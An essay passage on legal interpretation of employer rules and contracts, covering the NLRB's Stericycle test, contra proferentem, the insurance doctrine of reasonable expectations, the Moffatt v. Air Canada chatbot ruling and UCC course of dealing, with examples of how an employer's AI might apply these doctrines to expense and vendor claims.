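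The current test comes from the NLRB's *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* (2023), a dispute over a company's rules on personal conduct, conflicts of interest and the confidentiality of harassment complaints. The Board reads a rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job economically and is considering collective action. If this employee could reasonably read the rule as a threat, it is presumptively unlawful, whatever the employer intended and even if a harmless reading is also reasonable. The employer can rebut this presumption by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not.

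SHRM, an association of HR professionals, gives the example of a broad ban on negative comments about the company. Employees might think it bars them from complaining to each other about their pay. The Board's majority reasoned that people who fear dismissal will read an unclear rule broadly and avoid anything it might prohibit. It expected the employer, as the drafter, to word its rules narrowly enough to prevent this.

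*Stericycle* replaced the test from *Boeing* (2017), in which the Board had upheld an aircraft maker's restrictions on cameras at work. According to Workforce Bulletin, the *Boeing* test weighed a rule's possible effect on employees' rights against the employer's reasons for the rule. Hawaii Employers Council's *NLRB's Stericycle Decision on Employer Work Rules* (2023) lists the three categories the Board then used for rules: presumptively lawful, presumptively unlawful, and needing individual examination. The Board refined the test in 2019.

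| | Boeing, as refined in 2019 | Stericycle |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reading counts | A reasonable employee's | That of a reasonable employee who depends on the job and is considering collective action |
| What the Board's prosecutor must show | The employee *would* read the rule as interfering with protected rights | The employee *could* read it that way |
| Employer's interests | The Board weighs them against the effect on rights | The employer must prove that a narrower rule would not serve them |
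| Role of the rule's subject | Some types of rule are always lawful | The Board examines the wording of each rule |

Under Boeing, the Board approved whole types of rules, including some on confidential investigations, disparagement of the employer and outside jobs. The NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules* explains that the majority in Stericycle rejected this approach because it approved rules regardless of how the employer had worded them. Software could apply Boeing's categories fairly easily by sorting rules by subject, but to apply Stericycle it would have to examine each rule's wording and look for a narrower version.

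Employers' lawyers object that almost any rule can fail the Stericycle test. McDermott Will & Emery's *NLRB Decision Undercuts Work Rules and Policies* argues that even if many employees testified that they had never read a rule the way the Board did, it would make no difference. The Board reasonably answers that people who kept quiet because of a rule leave little evidence and may not want to testify against their employer. But a test that ignores how actual employees read a rule depends heavily on the imagination of the officials applying it. A survey of how employees read a rule would help both sides, especially if it were anonymous.

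### Reading the same rule in two directions

Contra proferentem and Stericycle both count unclear wording against the employer, but they rely on opposite readings. A court applying contra proferentem enforces the meaning that is better for the employee, while the Board, under Stericycle, treats the meaning that is worse for the employee as a reason to strike down the rule.

An instruction to "read every ambiguity in the employee's favor" could therefore lead an AI that checks a draft handbook to read the ban on negative comments as harmless and approve it. For that task, the AI should look for the most restrictive meaning a worried employee could reasonably find. When the company's AI later answers a question about the ban, it should not warn people against discussing their pay.

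However, a reassuring answer from the chatbot would not make the rule valid. The Board held as early as 1963 that ambiguous wording that might deter employees is invalid even if the employer interprets it lawfully in practice. The AI should therefore send the sentence to someone who can rewrite it.

### Whether Stericycle still stands

Stericycle appears to stand in December 2026, but it may soon be overruled. SHRM reported in April that it was still good law and that the Board was unlikely to overrule it without three Republican-appointed members. Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* reports that James Macy joined on August 17, giving Republicans their third seat. Nine days later, the Board's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, issued a memorandum on the precedents she wants to change. According to Benesch, a law firm, she is asking the Board to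 overturn Stericycle in a case against Honeywell. SHRM notes that the memorandum did not itself change the law and that regional offices must keep applying existing precedents.

The new majority began reversing precedents in September, starting with a decision on discipline for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. On September 29, Gruenberg's *NLRB plans mass trashing of pro-worker rules* (2026) still described looser standards for work rules as Carey's plan. That article leaves out the ruling on outbursts, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026), also from September, lists Stericycle among the decisions Carey wants reversed.

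The latest direct confirmation is more than two months old, so anyone relying on Stericycle should first check for a ruling in the Honeywell case. What would replace Stericycle is also unclear. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* predicts a less strict test, but not necessarily Boeing's, which critics found too complex. The Board changed its approach in 2004, 2017 and 2023, so an employer that writes the current test into its AI's instructions needs someone to keep them up to date.

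### The German rule on standard terms

Germany's Civil Code includes contra proferentem. Under section 305c(2), doubts about the meaning of standard terms count against the party that uses them. Section 310(4) has applied the law of standard terms to employment contracts since 2002, with allowance for the special features of labor law. It excludes collective agreements, as well as works agreements between an employer and an elected works council.

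Under the exclusion, the same sentence can fall under different rules at two German companies. Doubts about what "day" means in a meal policy count against an employer that imposes the policy as a standard contract term, but section 305c(2) does not apply if the employer negotiates the policy with its works council.

German courts also apply the doctrine only when there is real doubt. The Federal Labor Court requires at least two defensible interpretations, neither clearly preferable, and a remote possibility of another meaning is not enough.

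German courts can interpret an ambiguous consumer term in two steps. They first take the meaning most hostile to the customer and ask whether it would make the term invalid. If it wouldn't, they apply the meaning that favors the customer. An employer's AI could do the same with a workplace rule, checking the harshest reasonable reading before the company publishes the rule and applying the one kindest to employees afterwards.

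### Benefit plans and the power to interpret

American courts often don't read ambiguity in employee benefit plans against the employer. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally decide for themselves what a plan means, but should defer to the administrator if the plan gives it discretion to interpret the terms. Employers responded by writing this discretion into their plans. Several federal appeals courts then stopped applying contra proferentem to those plans, since a judge can't both defer to the administrator's reasonable reading and choose the reasonable reading that is worse for the employer. An employer that gives HR "sole discretion" to interpret its handbook is trying to get similar deference. Its AI should not assume that wording from a benefit plan has the same effect in a meal policy, or that a general policy of reading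 ambiguity in employees' favor applies to the company's health plan.

### Should an employer's AI read against the employer?

Whether the AI should use the doctrine depends partly on whether it acts as the employer's agent or more like a judge, but an employer has practical reasons to apply the doctrine when the system decides employees' claims. If the handbook is binding, a court might well read the ambiguity against the company anyway. The company can also correct unclear wording immediately, while an employee can only guess what it means. The sums are usually small, too. In the meal claim, the company pays an extra $35 and can avoid doing so on later trips by adding the word "24-hour".

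The case for reading ambiguity against the employer is weaker if a valid disclaimer makes the handbook non-binding. The employer would then be giving employees something that no court requires, and it might reasonably prefer to ask the finance director. Some employees may also learn to look for ambiguities. Requiring both readings to be reasonable would stop most of these attempts, but only if the AI does not accept every clever argument.

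The doctrine also suits benefits better than safety rules. Suppose a factory requires goggles "in the work area", but it is unclear whether that includes the walkway beside the machines. Reading the rule against the employer would let an employee leave her goggles off there, which may put her eyes at greater risk. The AI should tell her to wear them and report the unclear wording. Vague conduct rules need separate treatment because an employee may face discipline without having known what the rule prohibited.

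### How much disagreement is enough?

An AI can produce a second interpretation of almost any sentence, so the employer needs a threshold for how much disagreement makes a rule ambiguous. In Martínez's experiment, about a quarter of readers disagreed with the majority in the average dispute. If any disagreement were enough, the AI would decide nearly every contested rule against the employer, but if it required an even split, it would treat many doubtful sentences as clear.

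A company could ask 12 employees with no stake in the claim what a disputed sentence means. If they split seven to five, treating the sentence as ambiguous seems right. If they split eleven to one, the lone reader has probably made a mistake, though the company should still ask why. A split of nine to three is harder to judge. The company might accept three dissenters as enough for a $35 meal claim, because a wrong payment costs little, but want more disagreement before paying a disputed $20,000 bonus. The threshold is a policy choice, and the company should make it before it knows who will benefit.

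Running a model 12 times can't replace asking 12 people. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage for the sculptor's leaking bathtub, but few human readers did. A model's answers can also be consistent for a sentence that confuses employees, or vary for one that every employee understands. Statistical measures such as entropy can describe how widely answers vary, but they can't determine how much variation makes a sentence ambiguous.

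### Who drafted an AI-written policy?

An employer that publishes a travel policy written by a language model should still count as the drafter, even if its HR manager only requested the policy and skimmed the result. Section 206 covers the party from whom a writing "otherwise proceeds", and the German rule applies to the party that uses the terms. An employer could hardly escape the doctrine by hiring a law firm to write its handbook, and the same should hold if it uses software.

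Both justifications support treating the employer as the drafter when a model wrote the policy. The employer could have read the draft more carefully or asked the model to list its ambiguities, and the employees had no more say than if the employer had written the policy itself. The company that built the model is a poor candidate because it did not choose the policy or impose it on anybody.

A model that writes a policy and later interprets it may miss ambiguities in its own wording because it fills the gaps with the same assumptions both times. Arbel and Hoffman found that even different models tended to make the same mistakes on the same contracts. The employer should therefore have people test the draft, preferably including some who travel for work.

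If employees or their representatives helped write the policy, there is less reason to read its ambiguities against the employer. Letting staff comment on a finished draft at a meeting should not count as helping to write it, because the employer still chose the words.

### Two employees and one shift

Contra proferentem assumes that the drafter is one of the parties in dispute. Suppose a warehouse policy gives "the more senior employee" first choice of holiday shifts. Ana has worked for the company for nine years but moved to the warehouse last year. Ben has worked for the company for six years, all in the warehouse. Both want the same shift, and "senior" could refer to time with the company or time in the department.

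Reading the policy against the employer doesn't help, because the employer doesn't care whether Ana or Ben works the shift. Neither of them wrote the rule, and a reading that favors one harms the other. The AI would have to look at how the warehouse has assigned earlier shifts, consider what the rule is for, or refer the question to a manager. Sometimes the employer can bear the loss, for example by paying both the holiday rate and having only one come in. When it can't, an AI with a general instruction to "favor the employee" might favor whoever asked first.

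### When the vendor is the drafter

The doctrine works in the employer's favor when a supplier wrote the terms. Suppose a software supplier's standard terms charge $30 per "user" per month, and the employer has created 400 accounts but only 250 people log in. If "user" means anyone with an account, the monthly bill is $12,000. If it means someone who logs in, the bill is $7,500. If the contract doesn't define "user" and no other evidence settles its meaning, contra proferentem favors the second reading, which saves the employer $4,500 a month.

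The company's AI should not count on this money. A large customer may have negotiated the contract or accepted a clause saying that neither side drafted it. If the company has paid for every account under earlier contracts without complaint, a court may have no ambiguity left to resolve. The supplier's AI will probably also argue for $12,000.

An employer that wants unclear terms in a supplier's contract read against the supplier will find it awkward to refuse to apply the same rule to its own handbook. It could argue that the handbook, unlike the supplier's terms, is not a contract. That may be enough legally, but employees are likely to find it unpersuasive, since they had even less influence over the handbook's wording than the company had over the supplier's.

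### What "day" means in the meal claim

The employer wrote "up to $60 per day", and "day" could reasonably mean a calendar day or a 24-hour period. An AI applying contra proferentem as a last resort would first check the rest of the handbook and the shared evidence. If the meaning was still unclear, it would allow the employee two daily caps and approve the full $95, leaving aside the late filing.

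The doctrine helps the employee less with the deadline, because no reasonable reading of "30 days" includes day 40. She could argue that "must be filed" is ambiguous, since it may set a condition for payment or merely give an instruction. If both readings are reasonable, the second applies because it favors her, and she keeps the $95. If the handbook doesn't cover late claims, the AI has no competing meanings to choose between and needs another doctrine.

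Applying the rule claim by claim can also produce an odd result. Another employee travels from 8 a.m. on Monday to 8 p.m. on Tuesday. He spends $30 on Monday and $70 on Tuesday, including $20 on breakfast at 7 a.m. If "day" means a calendar day, the company pays $30 for Monday and the $60 maximum for Tuesday, or $90 in total. If it means a 24-hour period, the breakfast falls in the first period, each period totals $50, and he gets the full $100. The calendar-day reading, which helps the first employee, therefore costs this one $10.

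A court would see only one of these claims, but the AI may process both on the same afternoon. If it always chooses the reading that favors the claimant, "day" will have two meanings in the same company. Using the calendar day for everyone would be easier to explain and would help most overnight travelers, although the second employee could fairly complain that the company had resolved the ambiguity against him.

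## Reasonable expectations: the doctrine from insurance law

Contra proferentem helps an employee only if a sentence has two reasonable meanings. The doctrine of reasonable expectations can go further, and in some states it can even override clear wording.

The doctrine's modern form comes from a 1970 article by Robert Keeton, a Harvard law professor. *What to Reasonably Expect in the Coming Years from the Reasonable Expectations* (Park, 2013) quotes Keeton's principle that courts will honor policyholders' objectively reasonable expectations even though "painstaking study of the policy provisions would have negated those expectations". The test is what an ordinary person somewhat familiar with that type of insurance would expect. Keeton reasoned that insurers know most customers never read their policies and should not profit from limits that would surprise them. Open Casebook's *Atwater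 Creamery Co. v. Western National Mutual Insurance Co* notes that Keeton was describing what some judges already did when they claimed to be resolving ambiguities.

### Three versions of the doctrine

American courts disagree about how far the principle goes. Some apply it only when the text is ambiguous, choosing the meaning a policyholder would expect. Others refuse to enforce even a clear limit if the insurer put it where customers would not notice it. A few have let a reasonable expectation override a term that was both clear and openly placed.

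The three give different results in a variation on the meal claim. Suppose the handbook promised meals on "business travel" and defined that phrase as a trip of more than 24 hours, and the employee was away for 23 hours.

| Version | Definition in a glossary 40 pages later | Definition directly below the meal allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | No payment, because the definition is clear | No payment |
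| Rule against hidden terms | Payment | No payment |
| Full override | Payment | Payment, if ordinary employees would still expect an overnight trip to count |

Taylor (2003), in *Kay Wilkie v Auto-Owners Insur Co*, dismissed the tie-breaker as "just a surrogate for the rule of construing against the drafter". But it can still help an AI that handles many claims, because contra proferentem can give "day" one meaning for the employee with the $95 claim and another for the colleague with the early breakfast. An ordinary employee's expectation doesn't depend on who is claiming, so if most staff take "day" to mean a date, the AI can use the calendar day for both.

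*A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation* observes that a court applying the full override disregards clear language instead of interpreting it. An employer that asks an AI to interpret its handbook has not authorized the AI to ignore it. If the AI finds a clear term that would surprise most employees, it should refer the claim to someone who can waive the term, and it should suggest that the employer move or rewrite the term.

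### A burglary that left no marks

Over a weekend in April 1977, somebody entered a creamery's storage building in Atwater, Minnesota, and took farm chemicals worth $15,587.40. Two padlocks were missing, and investigators concluded that no employee was involved. The creamery had burglary insurance, but the policy defined burglary as theft by someone who forced their way in or out and left visible marks or damage where they did so. There were no such marks or damage, so the insurer refused to pay.

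In *Atwater Creamery Co. v. Western Nat. Mut*, Wahl (1985) rejected several arguments for setting aside the policy's definition of burglary. A Georgia court had called similar wording ambiguous, but Wahl found it clear. Other courts had treated visible marks as only one way to prove a burglary, which she thought ignored the definition. She also considered the definition's purpose, which was to prevent staged thefts and encourage customers to lock up. The creamery had locked up and nobody suspected fraud, but Wahl was uncomfortable relying on purpose alone because insurers are entitled to limit the risks they cover.

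Wahl ruled for the creamery because a business that buys burglary insurance reasonably expects it to cover thefts by outsiders, whether the burglar is clumsy or skilled. The definition was in effect a hidden exclusion. None of the directors who testified had read the policy, which was kept in a safe, and the plant manager had started reading it and given up. Wahl did not entirely excuse customers from reading their policies. She listed three things for courts to consider: whether the text is ambiguous, whether anyone told the customer about an important but obscure condition, and whether the public generally knows about such terms. Four justices agreed with the result but would have required the policy to be ambiguous, which they believed it was.

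### Terms the other side would have refused

Joel Darner's company in Arizona sold and leased cars. He wanted the people who leased them to have liability coverage of $100,000 per injury, but the renewed policy provided only $15,000. According to Darner, the insurer's agent told him not to worry because a second, broader policy would make up the difference. Darner never read that policy, which was as long as a book. A customer then injured a pedestrian, who recovered $60,000. The insurer paid only $15,000 because the second policy's definition of "insured" left out people who leased cars.

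The lower courts ruled for the insurer without a trial. Feldman (1984), in *Darner Motor Sales, Inc. v. Universal Underwriters Insurance*, sent the case back so that a jury or judge could decide what the agent had promised and whether Darner had a good reason not to read the policy. Feldman relied on section 211 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. Under section 211(3), a standard term is not part of the agreement if the drafter has reason to believe that the other party would have refused to agree if they had known about the term. A court can infer that the drafter had reason to believe this if the term is bizarre or oppressive, takes away the substance of something the parties expressly agreed to, or defeats the main purpose of the deal.

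Feldman adopted this version for standard-form contracts in general, not just insurance policies. It still applies in Arizona insurance law, and a practice guide by the law firm JSH (2025) names the case as the source of the state's doctrine. Because most policyholders expect their policy to cover every loss, Feldman said courts should protect only expectations that a promise has created, and not the "fervent hope usually engendered by loss".

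The test depends on what the drafter had reason to believe, and an employer with a policy-reading AI has unusually good evidence of what employees expect. If the AI has refused 200 meal claims for one-night trips under the glossary definition, the company has reason to know that employees don't expect that definition. The requirement that the other party would have refused to agree fits handbooks less well, because hardly anyone would turn down a job over a meal allowance. An employer borrowing the rule should instead ask whether the employee would have spent her own money if she had known about the definition.

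### The retreat

In a 1990 count that Taylor cites, ten states had clearly adopted the doctrine, seventeen had adopted some form of it at some time, and ten had declined to. Since then, several courts have cut it back. Florida's highest court rejected it in 1998, and Michigan's rejected it in 2003 in an opinion written by Taylor.

The Michigan case concerned a crash that killed the at-fault driver and a passenger in the other car, and injured the other car's driver. The other car's policy provided $100,000 for each person, less the total limits of the at-fault driver's insurance, which were $50,000. The injured driver and the passenger's estate had each received $25,000 from that insurance and argued that the insurer should subtract only that amount. The lower court agreed, partly because a customer would expect a payout that did not vary with the number of people hurt. Taylor found the text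 clear and objected that judges who guess at expectations and then rewrite the contract interfere with freedom of contract. Three years later, Neff, Saad and Bandstra (2006) applied this ruling to a man riding his own motorcycle and called his expectation of coverage "irrelevant".

Michigan's position is awkward to apply to handbooks because its courts, in *Toussaint*, allowed even employees who knew none of the details of a manual to enforce its promises. An employee there may be able to claim a benefit she never read about, even though a policyholder is bound by a limit he never read about.

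Minnesota also narrowed its own precedent. Aaron Carlson was crossing a street in 2003 when an uninsured driver hit him. His father's policy listed him as a driver but gave uninsured-motorist coverage to the "policyholder". The father testified that when he asked the agent whether his sons had the same insurance as their parents, the agent said yes. Anderson (2008), in *Carlson vs. Allstate Insurance Company*, assumed the testimony was true and still ruled for the insurer, over three dissents. The court had not used the doctrine to override clear terms since the creamery case. Anderson limited the doctrine to ambiguous terms and to extreme cases where an obscure and unexpected provision is the only notice of a major gap in coverage.

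Enforcing reasonable expectations against clear policy text is a minority position. *The Expectations Principle as a Regulative Ideal* describes it as a minor "doctrine" within a larger body of insurance law, and according to Open Casebook, the American Law Institute's restatement on liability insurance rejects it. An employer's AI should not assume that a court would enforce an expectation against clear text.

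Critics also object that the doctrine is unpredictable. According to Park, they argue that insurers can't price a risk without knowing which terms courts will enforce, so insurers raise premiums or narrow coverage, and other policyholders pay. Some insurers may also write even longer policies. Similarly, a company that has to pay unexpected meal claims might lower the cap from $60 to $50 for everyone.

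Unpredictability is easier to deal with in a workplace, because the company can survey its employees about what they expect a policy to provide, as it might survey them to test for ambiguity. The question needs careful wording, because asking what the policy *should* provide would measure what employees want.

### Extending the doctrine to handbooks

The case for extending the doctrine is that employees don't read handbooks, and employers know this and create expectations by other means. It would then be unfair for an employer to rely on a clause it never expected anyone to read.

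The premise that people don't read the full document is fairly well accepted for insurance, where customers often receive the policy long after buying it. It is less certain for handbooks, which staff can consult at any time. As the court recognized in *Woolley*, a handbook may also be the most reliable statement of employees' terms of employment. An employee who would never read 80 pages might still check the meal section before a trip. She is much less likely to check the glossary, so the premise supports a rule against hidden terms better than it supports a full override.

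Many employers ask staff to sign a form saying they have read the handbook, which makes it harder to show that the employer knew employees hadn't read it. But a signature collected on a busy first day is weak evidence of reading. A company that builds an assistant to answer questions about 7,000 policy pages, as IBM did, can hardly believe its employees have read them all.

The strongest premise is that employers shape expectations by other means. According to Park, courts in California, Illinois and West Virginia have held insurers to their brochures or summaries when the policy was more restrictive. The Illinois court did so even though the brochure stated that it was subject to the policy's conditions. An onboarding slide serves much the same purpose as a brochure.

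Even if all three premises hold, employees differ from policyholders. A policyholder pays a premium for coverage, while an employee usually pays nothing separately for a meal allowance, and her handbook may carry a valid disclaimer. But she spends her own money on company business before she learns how the company reads the rule, so the argument is stronger for travel expenses than for a discretionary bonus.

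### Freelancers who misread the rules

Workers can also misunderstand a policy even as they read it. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how freelancers interpret clients' rules on using AI. They interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed 100 more, and asked 145 clients what they allowed and what policies they had written. Another 100 freelancers then each judged five of those policies, one from each of five categories ranging from a ban on AI to full automation.

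The freelancers thought that bans, and policies limiting AI to minor tasks, allowed more than the clients intended, and that the most permissive policies allowed less. The two groups also disagreed about which tasks were minor. Freelancers counted drafting emails as minor, while clients thought it depended on the recipient. In some policies, the only instruction was to use "common sense" or "human judgment".

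Without clear rules, freelancers looked to the job for hints about whether they could use AI, such as low pay and short deadlines. One took a request for 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday as "a clear green light for AI". Under Feldman's limit, that expectation would probably fail, because a tight deadline is not a promise. An expectation based on a shared misunderstanding of "minor tasks" has a better claim to protection, because it comes from the client's own words.

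Freelancers who had worked under explicit AI policies before were better at interpreting new ones. This suggests that practice with clear rules helps, but the researchers did not assign that experience at random, so these freelancers may have differed in other ways. Hwang and colleagues also caution that freelance work may not resemble more stable employment. They counted a reading as correct if it matched what the client intended, whereas a court would ask what a reasonable worker would have understood.

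### If an AI can explain every clause

In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher consider language models that simplify, explain and compare contracts for consumers. Such tools challenge legal rules that assume ordinary people can't understand the fine print. An employer could likewise argue that an employee could have asked the AI what "business travel" meant in the handbook and received an answer in seconds.

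But she would first have to suspect that the phrase had an unusual meaning. The creamery's manager had no reason to ask whether burglary insurance covered burglars who left no marks. An AI that explains any clause on request makes a term easy to understand, but it does little for people who don't know the term exists.

Keeton's own version of the doctrine suggests a better approach, because it lets an insurer enforce a surprising limit if it pointed the limit out when the customer bought the policy. When the employee asks whether the company covers meals on tomorrow's trip, the AI could tell her, without a further question, that trips of 24 hours or less don't qualify. She could then eat cheaply or ask her manager for an exception, and she couldn't later claim that the limit surprised her. If the AI only answers "yes", the company has made her expectation of coverage more reasonable than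 before she asked.

### The airline chatbot

A Canadian tribunal has ruled on a wrong answer of this kind. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the site that ruled out applications after travel.

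Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the normal price and applied within a week, but the airline refused. When Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page.

Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss.

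Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the company's website. The link did not help Air Canada either, because the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another or check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defense failed because it did not submit them.

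Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares including taxes and charges. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The damages appear to be C$20 too low because of two addition errors. Rivers put the total Moffatt had paid C$10 too low and the total for the bereavement fares C$10 too high.

The decision is weak authority for other disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. A company that submitted its contract and had a prominent warning about the chatbot might do better. The reasoning about the website is still persuasive, and it applies at least as well to an employer's internal assistant, because the employer tells its staff to use the assistant.

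### After the company's own AI has answered

An employee's claim after a wrong answer depends partly on when she asked. Suppose the AI tells her on day 20 that she has 45 days to file, so she waits until day 40. The answer caused her to miss the deadline, much as the chatbot's answer led Moffatt to buy full-price tickets. If she first asks on day 35, she has already missed the deadline, so the same answer does her no harm. A misrepresentation claim would then probably fail, although she might understandably feel that the company should keep its word.

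How specific an assurance is also matters. Carlson's father got a general assurance, which did not help his son, while Darner's agent had allegedly addressed the exact limits Darner was worried about. An employee who is told "Yes, we cover meals on trips" is in roughly the position of Carlson's father, but one who is told "you have a separate $60 limit for each date" has an answer specific enough to plan around.

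Employers may want to add a notice telling staff to check every answer against the handbook. That would make it less reasonable for staff to rely on the assistant's answers, especially for large sums, but it conflicts with a decision to close the HR mailbox and send everyone to the assistant. A link to the relevant section is more useful if the assistant also quotes the sentence that limits the benefit.

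If an employee relied on a specific wrong answer from the company's assistant, a fair company would honor that answer for the employee and correct it for everyone else. The system that decides claims therefore needs access to what the assistant told the claimant. If it searches only the handbook, it may reject a claim for being late without finding that the company's own assistant advised the employee to wait.

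### The onboarding slide

The slide in the meal claim is the company's own statement and is evidence of what an ordinary employee would expect. As a tie-breaker, it modestly supports the calendar-day reading of "day" and a payment of $95, because somebody who has heard that the company covers meals would not expect it to pay only $60 toward two days of ordinary food.

The $60 cap would still apply if the employee had spent $90 on Monday alone. She might argue that the slide promised to cover meals without any limit, but a one-line slide is too general to create a reasonable expectation of unlimited meals. The cap isn't hidden, because it is in the same sentence as the allowance, and it isn't bizarre, because most of the expense policies Ramp studied had a daily meal cap.

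The slide is even weaker grounds for extending the deadline. Employees know that expense claims usually have one, and the handbook states this one openly. A reasonable employee might still be surprised to lose the whole $95 for filing ten days late, since the handbook doesn't mention that penalty. An AI using the rule against hidden terms could therefore refuse to treat an unstated forfeiture as part of the policy and send the claim to a person, but it could not tell the employee that the slide gave her 40 days to file.

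## Course of dealing in vendor contracts

Companies that buy from the same supplier for years often stop following their contract exactly. For example, the buyer might pay two weeks late without the supplier objecting, and eventually both treat this as normal. Under American commercial law, such conduct can affect what the contract requires, even if its wording seems clear.

The rules come from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose sale-of-goods provisions nearly every state has adopted. Section 1-303 defines course of performance, course of dealing and trade usage. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014).

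Suppose a hotel is on its third one-year contract with a coffee roaster. The current contract requires delivery "on the first of the month". When the first falls on a weekend, the roaster delivers on Monday, and the hotel has accepted this four times without complaint. Those deliveries are a course of performance because they took place under the current contract. During the first two contracts, the roaster gave credit for torn bags if the hotel reported them within two weeks. That history is a course of dealing, and it may supply a term if the current contract doesn't mention torn bags.

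Trade usage can bind the hotel even on its first order, provided the hotel is in the trade or has reason to know of the practice. If local coffee sellers regularly treat 98 kilos as satisfying an order for 100, such a hotel may have to accept 98.

A course of performance also requires that the other party knew what was happening, had a chance to object and went along with it. If a night porter signed for the Monday deliveries and nobody who knew the contract noticed the date, the roaster's case is weaker. Conduct that qualifies can explain, add to or limit the written terms, but the written terms prevail if the two cannot reasonably be reconciled.

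### The price of asphalt

The Ninth Circuit's *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981) shows how far conduct can limit a written price. Nanakuli, the second-largest asphalt paving contractor in Hawaii, bought its asphalt from Shell under a 1969 contract that set the price at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". On January 4, 1974, Nanakuli received a letter raising the price from $44 to $76 a ton, effective January 1. It asked to pay the old price for 7,200 tons it needed for work it had already bid on, and Shell refused.

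Nanakuli couldn't pass the increase on, because the government agencies that awarded the largest paving contracts did not allow price adjustments for materials. Suppliers on Oahu therefore gave pavers "price protection", which meant announcing increases in advance and charging the old price for work already bid on. Crushed rock suppliers did this routinely, and so did Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier. Chevron's written contract with Nanakuli's main rival didn't mention the practice either. Shell had raised its price only twice before under the contract, in 1970 and 1971, and had held the old price for four months the first time and three months the second.

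A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated it.

The judges rejected Shell's argument that the habits of rock suppliers were irrelevant because it sold only asphalt. They reasoned that the market was tiny and that Shell's local representative visited Nanakuli's offices at least weekly, so Shell should have known how suppliers there did business. Shell also argued that its earlier price protection was a waiver, a choice not to insist on its rights. Under the Code's official comments, waiver is the preferred explanation when conduct is unclear, and a single occasion is not a course of performance. But Shell had protected Nanakuli both times the issue had arisen. In 1970 a manager who had negotiated the contract had also written that Shell might "bargain" over the timing of an increase if Nanakuli would not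 accept it immediately. The judges took this as a sign that Shell thought Nanakuli was entitled to some protection.

The remaining question was whether price protection conflicted with the contract's wording. The judges said local practice would have negated the price term completely if it had allowed Nanakuli to set the price itself. But price protection applied only after an increase and only to work already bid on, so it was an exception that left the rest of the term intact.

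The appeals court held only that a reasonable jury could have found for Nanakuli. Judge Kennedy, who agreed with the result, stressed that the evidence of the custom was largely uncontradicted. Courts disagree about how much a custom can change a contract's written terms. One federal appeals court allowed evidence that a fixed quantity of phosphate was merely a projection, while a trial court in Georgia rejected the same argument about concrete.

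The Shell managers who refused Nanakuli's request were new to the job and had never seen Nanakuli's contracts. They had someone search the files, but because of a reorganization the files contained nothing from before 1972. They refused without asking the Hawaii representative, who knew about the earlier price protection. A company's AI could easily make the same mistake by treating missing records as proof that nothing happened. It should report how far back its records go and suggest whom to ask about earlier years.

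### Waiver and the return to strict terms

Whether past leniency was a waiver or evidence of what the contract meant matters most for future dealings. In November 1970 Shell wrote to its Hawaiian customers that it would stop guaranteeing prices for construction projects. The letter could have ended price protection if it had been only a waiver, but not if it was part of the 1969 agreement, which Shell could not change without Nanakuli's consent.

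Section 2-209(5) of the Code, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* (2025), lets a party withdraw a waiver and restore the strict terms for the part of the contract that nobody has performed yet. The other party must receive reasonable notice, and the withdrawal must not be unjust given how that party has relied on the waiver. A supplier that has accepted late payment for a year could therefore insist on punctual payment from next month, but it would have trouble applying the deadline to an invoice that was already late when it gave notice.

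Many contracts allow changes only in a signed document. If the supplier's manager agrees by phone to accept payment after 45 days, that agreement may be invalid as an amendment but still count as a waiver of the contract's payment deadline.

Suppliers use no-waiver clauses to try to keep past leniency from waiving their rights. In *Westbrook Resources Ltd v Globe Metallurgical Inc*, an English case published by the National Archives, the supplier's conditions require payment within 30 days and state that no "forbearance or indulgence" counts as a waiver. The clause protects only the supplier, so a buyer that overlooks late deliveries cannot rely on it.

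A no-waiver clause makes it harder to argue that silence gave up a right, but American courts often hold that a party can waive the clause itself by ignoring it for long enough. Shell's printed form also had a clause limiting the use of waivers and past dealings. The Ninth Circuit concluded that this clause did not exclude past dealings for every purpose, because under the Code's comments the parties are presumed to have taken those dealings for granted unless they "carefully negated" them.

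### An AI that pays invoices

Suppose a company's AI pays a vendor for packaging. The contract requires payment within 30 days and sets a late fee of 1.5 percent a month. The AI has paid 24 invoices on day 45, and the vendor has accepted each payment without charging the fee. The AI then pays a twenty-fifth invoice, for $40,000, on day 45, and the vendor bills a $300 late fee. The arithmetic is right, since the fee for a full month would be $600 and the payment was half a month late.

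| How the past payments count | Fee on this invoice | Later invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $300 | Due on day 30 |
| As a waiver | $0 | Due on day 30 after reasonable notice |
| As a course of performance showing a 15-day grace period | $0 | No fee until day 45, unless both sides agree to a change |
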